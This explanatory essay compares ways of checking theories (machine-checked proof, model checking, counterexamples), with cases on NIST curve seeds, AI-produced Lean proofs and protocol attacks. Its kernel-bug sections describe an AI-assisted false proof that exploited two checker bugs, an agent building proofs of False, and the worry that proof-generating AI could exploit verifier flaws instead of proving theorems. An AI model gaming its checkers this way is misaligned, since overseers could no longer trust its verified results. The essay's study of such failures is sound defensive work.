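# Ways to check a theory besides human criticism: proof, model checking, counterexamples, simulation, causal analysis and experiment

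## What it means to check a theory

People can check whether a theory is true by asking experts to criticise it, or by applying a procedure whose result depends little on anyone's opinion, such as a computer-checked proof or a controlled experiment. Experts can criticise almost anything. Procedures apply to fewer theories, but their results can be much more conclusive where they do apply. The choice between them matters more now that AI systems propose theories, proofs and designs faster than people can read them.

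### A theory settled by recomputation

In October 2026 a procedure of this kind settled an old puzzle in cryptography. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports how one of its Claude models traced the "seed" numbers behind a set of US cryptographic standards to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the standards in 2000. They concern elliptic curves, which are equations with fixed coefficients. Much of the world's secure web traffic relies on these curves. The designers derived one coefficient of each curve by running a 160-bit string, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds and never explained them. Hashing prevents a designer from choosing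 a weak curve first and then working back to its seed, but a designer could still try billions of seeds until one produced a weak curve. Some people suspected the NSA of doing this.

The best available account is second-hand and comes from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves. He remembered hashing a joke sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", but had forgotten the exact wording. He tried every similar phrase he could think of, and none matched. In 2023, after Solinas's death, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to whoever could recover the lost inputs, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*.

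The Claude model found the real origin in under half an hour, after an employee asked it the question without hints. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), it set the joke aside, guessed that a 1990s program would have used a standard random number generator of the period, and compared 34 generator combinations with the published values. In several seeds, the top bits of the 32-bit blocks were always zero, which is typical of a generator in the standard C library. The model then reconstructed the generator's internal state from the seeds and ran the generator backwards to its starting values, which were clock readings taken between May 1997 and April 1998.

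The resulting procedure feeds the time, in seconds, to the generator's starting function. It then draws bytes one at a time, cuts them into strings of 20, and tests each string by the rules of the standard until one gives a valid curve. With the clock at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd string is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reimplemented the procedure in the programming language Go and reproduced the result.

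Nobody has to trust Anthropic, the model or Valsorda to accept this, because luck cannot explain the match. Enter.co's *Curvas ECDSA* reports that each of the ten recovered states regenerates all 160 bits of its seed. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and the deepest hit in Valsorda's listing is the 7,026th string, so the recipe could have produced about 4 × 10¹¹ different strings. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ strings of 160 bits. If the theory were false, the chance of hitting one given seed would be around one in 10³⁶, or one in 10³⁵ after allowing for the 34 combinations. The zeros that first pointed to the generator were much weaker evidence, though enough to justify a closer look. Infobae gives their probability under pure chance as one in 5,810, so with 34 combinations to try, a coincidence of that size could turn up about once in 170 searches.

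They settled where the seeds came from, but left other questions open. The recipe yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why NIST skipped the rest. The seed for B-163, a different type of curve, is still unexplained. It takes a further argument to show that the NSA didn't rig the curves, and Valsorda gives one. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way of rigging a curve that relied on a free choice among 2⁷⁰ seeds. A designer who could pick any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable strings after it, would have had only about 2³⁰ options, roughly a trillion times too few. This strong argument rules out that technique. But the wider conclusion, that no backdoor of any kind could work with so few options, depends on what cryptographers believe about how backdoors work, which rerunning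 the generator cannot confirm.

### The terms

A *candidate theory* is a proposed explanation or general claim, from a person or a machine, whose truth is not yet settled. Solinas's joke sentence and the clock-started generator were both candidate theories. A *check* is any procedure that produces a verdict on a candidate theory. This definition is deliberately broad enough to include both a referee's report and a computation.

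A check's *false acceptance rate* is the share of false theories it passes, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of true theories it rejects. A check is *sound* if it never passes a false claim, so its false acceptance rate is zero. Soundness alone is not enough, since a check that rejects everything is sound but useless. Proof assistants (programs in which people write proofs as code for mechanical checking) are valuable because they are sound and still pass a great deal of real mathematics. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, calls the proof assistant a "sound, deterministic verifier" and contrasts it with fields that have no such checker. For example, AI agents that turn data into written analyses mostly grade their own work.

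A mechanical check tests a theory only indirectly. Somebody first has to write a precise statement for it to test, the *specification*, which may differ from what the theory's author meant. This difference is called the *specification gap*. The gap is tiny for the seeds, because "this program, started at this second, outputs these bytes" is very nearly the whole theory. If the theory had been "the curves are safe", the same program would have tested only part of it.

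The gap can be much wider for some subjects than for others. Some claims concern formal objects, such as numbers, programs or board games, whose behaviour follows entirely from their definitions. A proof or a computation can settle these claims permanently. Claims about the world, such as that a drug lowers blood pressure, require observation at some point, and observations can mislead because of faulty instruments, unrepresentative samples or chance. Many theories, including the seeds theory, involve both kinds of claim. The seeds theory relies on the formal fact that a program turns a certain starting value into a certain string, but it also makes the historical claim that somebody at the NSA ran such a program in August 1997. People believe the historical claim because of the formal fact and because a coincidence would be extremely improbable.

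Engineers distinguish *verification*, which means establishing that a team built or solved something correctly, from *validation*, which means establishing that it was the right thing to build or solve. Verifying a program that forecasts an epidemic means showing that it solves its equations accurately. Validating it means finding out whether those equations describe how the disease spreads, including whether people stay at home once they hear about it. A fully verified program can still forecast badly. Usage is looser outside engineering, and many writers on AI, including Ding and colleagues, use "verification" for nearly any check on a result.

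### How much a passed check is worth

A check's error rates do not by themselves tell anyone how far to believe a theory that has passed. That also depends on how likely the theory was beforehand. Let *p* be this prior probability, *t* the pass rate of true theories (one minus the false rejection rate) and *f* the false acceptance rate. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a theory is true, given that it has passed, is

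pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the share of all candidates that are true and pass. The denominator adds the share that are false but pass.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate theories are true (p = 0.1), and a check passes true theories with probability t = 0.9 and false ones with probability f. It passes 90 of the true theories. If f = 0.05, it also passes 45 of the 900 false ones, so a theory that passes is true with probability 90/135, or 67%. If f = 0.001, it passes about one false theory, and the probability rises to 99%. Lowering f helps far more here than raising t. With f = 0.05, passing every true theory (t = 1) would raise the probability only from 67% to 69%. A theory that fails the check with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 is true with probability about 1%, down from 10% before the check.

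A theory that passes the same check is less likely to be true when true theories are rarer. With p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, 1,000 candidates yield 9 true passes and about 50 false ones, so a theory that passes is only 15% likely to be true. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of AI discovery, in which a system generates candidates, a verifier filters them, and the system retrains on those that pass. The verifier accepts valid candidates at one rate and invalid ones at another, corresponding to t and f. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new valid candidates become scarcer, so the tolerable rate of false acceptance shrinks. If the error rate stays constant, even a small one eventually lets in invalid results faster than new valid ones, which the paper calls a contamination trap. In the notation above, false passes outnumber true ones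 once f exceeds pt/(1 − p). For t = 0.9, that threshold is 10% when one candidate in ten is true and 0.9% when one in a hundred is.

A sound check has f = 0, so the formula gives certainty for any specification that passes, however unlikely it was to begin with. The theory can still be false, because the specification may not express it correctly. Suppose that for 3 in every 100 false theories, somebody has written a specification that happens to be true, and the software correctly passes it. Then f is 0.03 for the theories, and with p = 0.1 and t = 0.9, a theory that passes has a 77% chance of being true.

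The formula is hard to use because people rarely know p for a real stream of proposals, and f varies with the kind of false theory being checked. A check that catches 95 in 100 honest mistakes may catch far fewer errors from a system trained to pass it.

### Conjecture and criticism

The best-known account of checking in the philosophy of science is Karl Popper's, set out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934 in German) and *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). Popper held that theories are conjectures. No number of favourable observations can establish a universal claim, because the claim also covers cases nobody has observed, but one genuine contrary case contradicts it. He concluded that scientists should propose theories that could turn out wrong, try hard to refute them, and keep each one only until it is refuted.

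On this view, a good theory would be easy to refute if it were wrong. The joke-sentence story was almost impossible to refute, because it amounted to the claim that some suitable sentence existed, and no number of failed guesses could disprove that, whereas a single wrong byte would have refuted the clock theory.

Popper would have objected to the formula in the previous section, because it starts from a theory's probability and raises it. He called a theory that had passed serious tests "corroborated", but he denied that corroboration makes a theory more probable. A follower of Popper can still use f to measure how demanding a test is.

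Popper counted experiments and logical arguments of every kind as criticism, but in practice criticism usually came to mean the opinion of other experts, mainly because most theories had no other check available. An expert can check a theory without a specification by reading it as its author meant it and objecting where the wording falls short. The same reader can also object to an arithmetical slip, a missing control group or a pointless question, and usually does so unpaid. Learned societies were consulting referees by the nineteenth century, but the practice became nearly universal among journals only after the Second World War, when papers had grown too numerous and specialised for editors to judge alone. Referees have not done well in studies of how reliably they catch errors.

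Critics also depend on what authors release. Of the 24 AI research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without these, a sceptic who wants to recompute a result has to judge the write-up instead.

### Six procedures

Six procedures can do part of the work of human critics. In a machine-checked proof, a person or a program derives a claim from stated assumptions, and a computer checks every step. In model checking, a program explores every state that a formal model can reach to see whether a stated property always holds. Statisticians use the same term for a different activity, comparing a fitted model with data. In a search for counterexamples, investigators look for a single case in which a general claim fails. In a simulation, they run a theory's mechanism on a computer and compare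 the results with what they know or expect. Causal analysis combines data with explicit assumptions to work out whether one thing causes another or merely accompanies it. In a targeted experiment, researchers intervene in the world at a point where the theory and its rivals predict different results.

Proof and model checking apply to formal objects, so they can check claims about the world only through a formal description of it. Causal analysis and experiment study the world directly. Counterexamples can be formal or empirical, such as a number that disproves a conjecture or a patient whom a treatment harms. A simulation is a computation, but its value usually depends on how well it matches something outside the computer.

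## The case for machine-checked proof

A mathematical proof is in principle a chain of small steps from stated assumptions to a conclusion, and anybody patient enough could check every step, but mathematicians in practice publish a much shorter argument that persuades specialists such a chain exists. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues argue in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* that this gap endangers the status of mathematics as an exact science, because proofs have become so sophisticated that people can barely follow them. They suggest using proof assistants to close it.

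Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, reached the same view through his own mistakes. Around 1990 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about structures called ∞-groupoids. In 1998 the mathematician Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that the theorem was false. Simpson could not say where the published proof went wrong, and Voevodsky kept believing the proof until 2013. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), he concluded that specialists rarely check a technical argument in detail when they trust its author and it resembles arguments they already accept. He wanted a computer to check his proofs instead.

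The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn started building Automath, a system for machine-checked proof, in the late 1960s. He required a proof assistant to produce complete proofs that a very simple program can check, a requirement now known as the de Bruijn criterion. The assistant itself may be huge and full of faults, because a sceptic can ignore it and read the simple program, or write another one.

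The best-known advocates today are Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who writes the blog Xena, and Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean at Microsoft in 2013. They argue that a reader who accepts the axioms and understands the statement of a theorem needs to trust only a small checker, regardless of the proof's length or origin. The checker applies the same test to proofs from a Fields medallist, a student and an AI model known for confident errors, so the author's reputation, which misled Voevodsky's readers, no longer matters.

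### How a proof assistant works

Lean and Rocq rely on an idea from logic called propositions as types. Programmers use types to sort data. The number 5 has the type `Nat`, for natural number, and a function that doubles natural numbers has the type `Nat → Nat`. A program called a type checker checks whether an expression has its stated type.

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof of that statement as an expression, or *term*, of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the term has that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that some number has a property is a pair consisting of such a number and a proof that it has the property. `False`, the standard contradiction, is a type with no terms.

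The following Lean code proves that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exists m + n
  omega
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, `a` and `b`. The second gives the hypotheses that `a` is twice some number (`ha`) and that `b` is twice some number (`hb`). The third gives the conclusion, that `a + b` is twice some number `k`. The word `by` begins the proof, which consists of commands called *tactics*.

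The first `obtain` unpacks `ha` into a number `m` and a proof, `hm`, that a = 2m. The second does the same for `b`. The line `exists m + n` supplies m + n as the number the conclusion requires, which leaves a + b = 2(m + n) to prove. `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic of this kind, proves it from `hm` and `hn`.

Each tactic builds part of a term. After the last tactic runs, Lean passes the term to the kernel, which checks that its type is the stated theorem. In this example the term is a function that takes the two numbers and the two hypotheses and returns m + n paired with a proof of the equation. `omega` is a large program and may contain bugs, but if it builds a bad term, the kernel rejects it. Users can therefore write new tactics, or let an AI model write whole proofs, without adding to what a reader has to trust.

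A Lean user who gets stuck can write `sorry` in place of any proof. Lean accepts the theorem with a warning, so the user can work on the rest of the argument and come back later. A list of problems from the American Institute of Mathematics contains the line `theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry`, which states the Riemann hypothesis precisely without proving it.

Users can also declare axioms, which are statements Lean takes as given. Somebody could declare that 2 + 2 = 5 and then prove anything, since a contradiction implies every statement. The command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including `sorry`. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms: that equivalent propositions are equal, that related objects become equal in a quotient, and the axiom of choice.

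A file that compiles may prove very little. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous Sonny built six deceptive files that all compiled without errors, five of which seemed to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposed two, and rechecking exposed a third, which had skipped the kernel. The other three passed every automatic check because Sonny had tampered with definitions or types, which only a person reading the formal statement would notice.

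### Seventeen million lines

The main obstacle to machine-checked proof used to be the labour it required. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project to formalise the prime number theorem, in which software engineers with a few free hours at weekends worked through one small goal at a time. AI has made formalisation much faster. In September, Nature's *Anthropic AI ‘formalizes’ proof of Fermat’s last theorem in just 11 days* (2026) reported that Claude had produced a checked proof of the theorem 13 million lines long. In November, the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that the work's 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean.

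In both cases people had already written the mathematics, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with Claude. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The proof came with a four-page note but no conventional paper. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, so ordinary refereeing could hardly have begun.

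The statement, only a few lines long, is that wherever the zeta function is zero, apart from the negative even integers, the real part of its input is 1/2. This wording was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so Alpöge and Claude did not choose it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes the work behind it. To know what Alpöge proved, a reader can read the statement and the definitions it uses, without reading the 17 million lines that the machine checks.

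Mathematicians started checking the files at once. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 of them and confirmed that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). These theorems include versions of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and a newer checker called con-leche took just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, hit a limit on computation steps in five files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. He also examined whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which helps to test whether Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly.

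The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mathematicians will spend some of that time understanding the proof, which the kernel doesn't help with. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already drafted an explanation of its methods for them.

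Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using Lean to check Claude's output is not circular, because the two programs have little in common. Claude is a statistical model that can produce plausible nonsense, whereas Lean's kernel applies fixed rules literally.

OpenAI's October release shows how much less certain results are when only part of the work is in Lean. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, and that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair proofs.

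About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. The three withdrawn papers did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Formalisation should catch a sign error of this sort, because the kernel would reject the step that depended on it. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean made the difference. One mistake caused all three, and since more than half of the papers had no Lean code, it could easily have occurred among them by chance. A paper with "some Lean code" may also make claims that the code doesn't cover. Buzzard accepts that such code is an important signal, but he wants people to run some tests before relying on code written by an AI model. By mid-November nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

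### When the kernel is wrong

The advocates' case depends on the kernel, which is itself a program of several thousand lines. A single soundness bug can ruin that case, because anyone who can derive `False` can derive every other statement. Nearly all the major proof assistants have had such bugs.

A recent example concerns the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean with no `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did Nanoda, an independent checker. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, recounts the episode in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* and says he is not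 gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own.

Two unrelated bugs let the false proof through. De Moura explained them in a post-mortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug in Lean's kernel involved *inductive types*, which users define by listing the ways to build their elements. Some of these types refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle such a type, the kernel generates an auxiliary one, and it left out any parameter that did not appear in the rules for building elements. The kernel therefore never checked the expression supplied for that parameter, and an ill-formed one could lead it to accept a proof of `False`.

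Lean's normal front end checks the expression, so the attack works only through a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. Nanoda also checked the expression, but it failed to verify the type name in expressions that extract a field from a record. The false proof put such an expression in the place that Lean's kernel did not check.

Jeremy Chen had already reported Nanoda's bug, and it was fixed about a week before the Lean bug was reported, so a current copy of Nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Two programs are unlikely to fail on the same proof by accident, but an attacker can look for a bug in each and design one proof that exploits both, so needing two bugs gives less protection against a deliberate attack.

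People found more bugs before and after the Collatz case. In March 2026, users working with Claude found seven in Rocq. On 22 July, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release by the non-profit that develops Lean, fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) fixed several more in August, including one that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. The kernel stored which expressions it had found equal and chained these results together, so whether it accepted two expressions as equal could depend on what it had checked earlier. An OpenAI agent used this bug to construct two proofs of `False`. Nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on another of the August bugs.

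Faults outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a tiny, meaningless "proof" that Lean displayed with the usual tick marks. The "proof" exploited a function for cutting up strings of text, not a fault in the kernel's rules.

These bugs matter little for honest work. The attacks needed carefully crafted input that a mathematician is very unlikely to write by accident, and ordinary mistakes such as a dropped minus sign still produce an error message. An AI system trained to produce proofs that pass is more worrying, because exploiting a bug might be easier than proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent attack Lean this way without being asked to. That is reassuring, but it is one developer's experience, and models good enough to find these bugs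 had existed for only a few months.

### Checking the checker

Lean's developers responded by making it easier to check a proof outside the program that built it. A Lean file can run its own code while Lean compiles it, and that code may interfere with a kernel in the same process. Users can avoid this by exporting the finished proof as plain data and checking it separately. Doing so protected them from Hulin's bug, but the Collatz bug worked even on proofs checked this way, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), so they also needed a second, up-to-date kernel.

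Anyone can write such a kernel, because the rules are public and fairly short. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that hosts them. When two disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, and Lean FRO (2026) points out that running either one alone would not have revealed it. But the checkers are not fully independent. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its author had carried over the official kernel's treatment of inductive types.

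The more ambitious response was to prove a kernel correct. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a kernel called con-leche and a proof that it is consistent. "Consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of `False`. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, which assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche needs 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, so the extra assurance does not slow it down.

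The joint statement on the Riemann hypothesis says that con-leche and a sister program, con-ron, cannot accept an incorrect proof. But De Moura says con-leche could still accept one, because the compiler that turns it into machine code, or its runtime system, may have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. An incorrect proof would now probably have to exploit similar faults in two separate compilers or runtimes. The chance of that seems very small, although nobody has measured it.

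Repairs have also been fast. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz "disproof" to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Once a kernel is fixed, old proofs can be run through it again, and con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Human referees could not recheck the mathematical literature nearly as quickly if they found that they had been overlooking a kind of mistake.

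This evidence supports the advocates' main claim if several current kernels, not just one, have checked the exported proof. An error is then more likely to come from misreading the formal statement than from a bad step in the proof.

### What proof can reach

Proof can settle claims about algorithms and software as well as mathematics, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of its programming language. An engineer can prove that a sorting routine returns a sorted list for every input, whereas testing checks only the inputs tried.

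Compilers, which translate source code for a machine to run, are a good test of the value of machine-checked proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) fed randomly generated programs to a range of compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved its core correct in Rocq. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no case where that core produced wrong code. The faults they found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover.

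Gopinathan had a similar experience with lean-zip, a data-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. In kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*, he reports that he found no memory faults in the proved code, but found bugs in Lean's runtime and in a parser that nobody had proved correct.

The proof may also be about something slightly different from the software people use. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. The team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound and has other properties. But the protocol exists in three versions, in a paper, in Lean and in the running code, and the team does not promise that all three match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).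 The team also wrote a fast C++ verifier for everyday use. It agreed with the slow Lean verifier on every test proof, which is good evidence that the two are equivalent but doesn't prove it.

A proof about a theory of the world shows only what follows from the theory's assumptions. In *Using Isabelle/HOL to Verify First-Order Relativity Theory*, Mike Stannett and István Németi (2014) wrote down axioms for special relativity and had Isabelle check a proof that no inertial observer (one who is not accelerating) can travel faster than light. The check does not show whether light behaves as the axioms say, but the proof makes the theory easier to refute. If physicists observed an inertial observer travelling faster than light, the theory's defenders could not reply that the theory allowed it. They would have to give up an axiom or dispute the observation.

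## The case for model checking

Model checking searches exhaustively for violations of a stated property, so nobody has to find a proof first. A computer can in principle complete the search if the system has finitely many states. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, developed the method in the early 1980s and later won the Turing Award for it. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) argue in *Model Checking* that automated search can verify large systems for which proofs were too hard to construct by hand.

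They also argue that the method is most useful when the property fails. A model checker then usually returns the exact sequence of steps that breaks the property, whereas a failed proof attempt may mean that the claim is false or only that nobody has found the right argument. Most programs contain mistakes, so engineers need such a counterexample more often than a proof that the program is correct. Leslie Lamport created TLA+, a language for describing a design precisely enough that a model checker can explore it before anyone writes the code.

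### States, transitions and properties

A *state* describes everything the model tracks at one moment, such as the value of each variable and the line each program has reached. A *transition* is a single step from one state to another. Formally, a model M consists of a set of states S, a relation R ⊆ S × S that defines the possible transitions, and a labelling L that lists the basic facts true in each state.

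Engineers write properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and F means "eventually". If C₁ and C₂ mean that processes 1 and 2 are using a shared file, then G¬(C₁ ∧ C₂) means that they never use it at the same time. If T₁ means that process 1 is trying to get the file, then G(T₁ → F C₁) means that whenever it tries, it eventually succeeds. Engineers call "never" properties *safety* properties and "eventually" properties *liveness* properties.

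### Two processes and a lock

Suppose two processes share a file and use a lock to take turns. Each process reads the lock. If it is free, the process sets it to "taken" and starts using the file. If it is taken, the process reads it again. To keep the example small, a process never stops using the file once it starts.

Each process has three possible stages and the lock has two values, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The system can reach only nine of them from its starting state:

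| State | Process 1 | Process 2 | Lock | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about to read | about to read | free | 1, 2 |
| 1 | about to set | about to read | free | 3, 4 |
| 2 | about to read | about to set | free | 4, 5 |
| 3 | using file | about to read | taken | 3 |
| 4 | about to set | about to set | free | 6, 7 |
| 5 | about to read | using file | taken | 5 |
| 6 | using file | about to set | taken | 8 |
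| 7 | about to set | using file | taken | 8 |
| 8 | using file | using file | taken | 8 |

A model checker starts at state 0, lists the states one step away, then those two steps away, and so on until it finds no new states. It reaches state 8, where both processes are using the file, by the path 0, 1, 4, 6, 8. Process 1 reads the lock and finds it free. Process 2 does the same before process 1 has set it. Each then sets the lock and starts using the file. Ordinary testing could miss this error for years, because it occurs only if process 2 reads the lock in the brief gap between process 1 reading it and setting it.

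The usual fix is a processor instruction that reads and sets the lock in one indivisible step. This removes the "about to set" stage and leaves only three states: nobody is using the file, process 1 is, or process 2 is. The checker visits all three, which proves that the two processes never use the file at the same time.

"Eventually" properties need a different search, because no finite path can show that something never happens. To check that some process eventually gets the file in the original system, the checker starts with the states where one already has it (3, 5, 6, 7 and 8). It then repeatedly adds any state whose next states are all in the set. This adds state 4, then 1 and 2, then 0, so the property holds from the start. But process 2 may never get the file, which the checker shows with a path that goes from 0 to 1 to 3 and then loops at 3 for ever.

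### State explosion

The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Ten processes with three stages each have 59,049 combinations, and 20 such processes have about 3.5 billion. Forty yes-or-no variables have about 1.1 trillion combinations, and listing them at 40 bits each would take 5.5 terabytes. In 2009, Clarke and colleagues put the practical limit for listing states one by one at around a million. Bigger computers have raised that limit, but each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Researchers have three main remedies.

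*Symbolic model checking* uses a formula to describe a set of states instead of listing them. With 40 variables, the formula "the first variable is true" covers 550 billion states. In 1987 Ken McMillan realised that a compact kind of diagram for logical formulas could also represent a system's transitions. This let researchers check some systems with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised that to more than 10¹²⁰. The method still covers every reachable state, so it keeps the full guarantee. However, the diagrams are not always compact. For circuits that multiply two numbers, they grow exponentially however the engineer orders the variables.

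*Bounded model checking* looks only for violations within some number of steps, k. It builds one large logical formula:

I(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ))

Here I(s₀) means that s₀ is a starting state, each R means that one state can follow another, and the last part means that at least one state on the path breaks the property. A program called a SAT solver looks for values that make the formula true, and any solution it finds is a counterexample. For the faulty lock, the formula has no solution at k = 3 but has one at k = 4. Clarke describes a circuit with 9,510 memory elements where the shortest path to a bug was 37 steps. The formula had about 4 million variables, and the solver found the bug in 69 seconds.

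A clean result doesn't rule out an error at step k + 1. The search is exhaustive if k is large enough to reach every state, but working out how large k must be can be very hard. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write machine-checked proofs about TLA+ designs, is motivated by this limitation, since a proof can establish a property without any bound.

*Abstraction* merges many states into one. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, and the claim is that it never equals 7. The checker might keep only three abstract states: below 7, exactly 7 and above 7. It then reports a violation, because a counter below 7 could go from 5 to 7. The real counter is never at 5, so the checker can't reproduce the violation on it. The checker uses this false alarm to refine the abstraction, and rules out the violation by also recording whether the number is odd or even.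 The refined abstraction has only a handful of states, however high the counter can go.

Such an abstraction allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If no path in it breaks a rule, no path in the real system does either, so the guarantee covers claims that something never happens or that it eventually happens on every path. It does not cover claims that some path exists, such as "the system can always be restarted", because that path may exist only in the abstraction. For systems with infinitely many states, the refinement may never end.

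### A protocol broken after 17 years

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers confirm each other's identity over a network. Anybody can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob can decrypt it. Leaving out the steps that fetch the keys, the protocol has three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob.
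2. Bob sends back Alice's number and a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Alice's number and only Alice could have read Bob's, so each seems to have proof of the other's identity. In 1989 Needham, Michael Burrows and Martín Abadi published a logical argument that the protocol was correct.

Lowe's *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (1995) showed that the protocol was not secure. The attacker, Mallory, is an ordinary user of the network, and the attack begins when Alice contacts him for some legitimate reason. Mallory decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it on as if he were Alice. Bob's reply contains a number and is encrypted for Alice, so Mallory cannot read it, but he can forward it to her. Alice takes it for Mallory's own reply, decrypts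 it and sends him the number. Mallory passes the number to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can ask him to transfer Alice's money.

Meadows explains in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* that the earlier argument missed this because its logic assumed that participants do not divulge secrets. Alice follows the rules exactly, yet she gives Mallory a number that Bob meant only for her.

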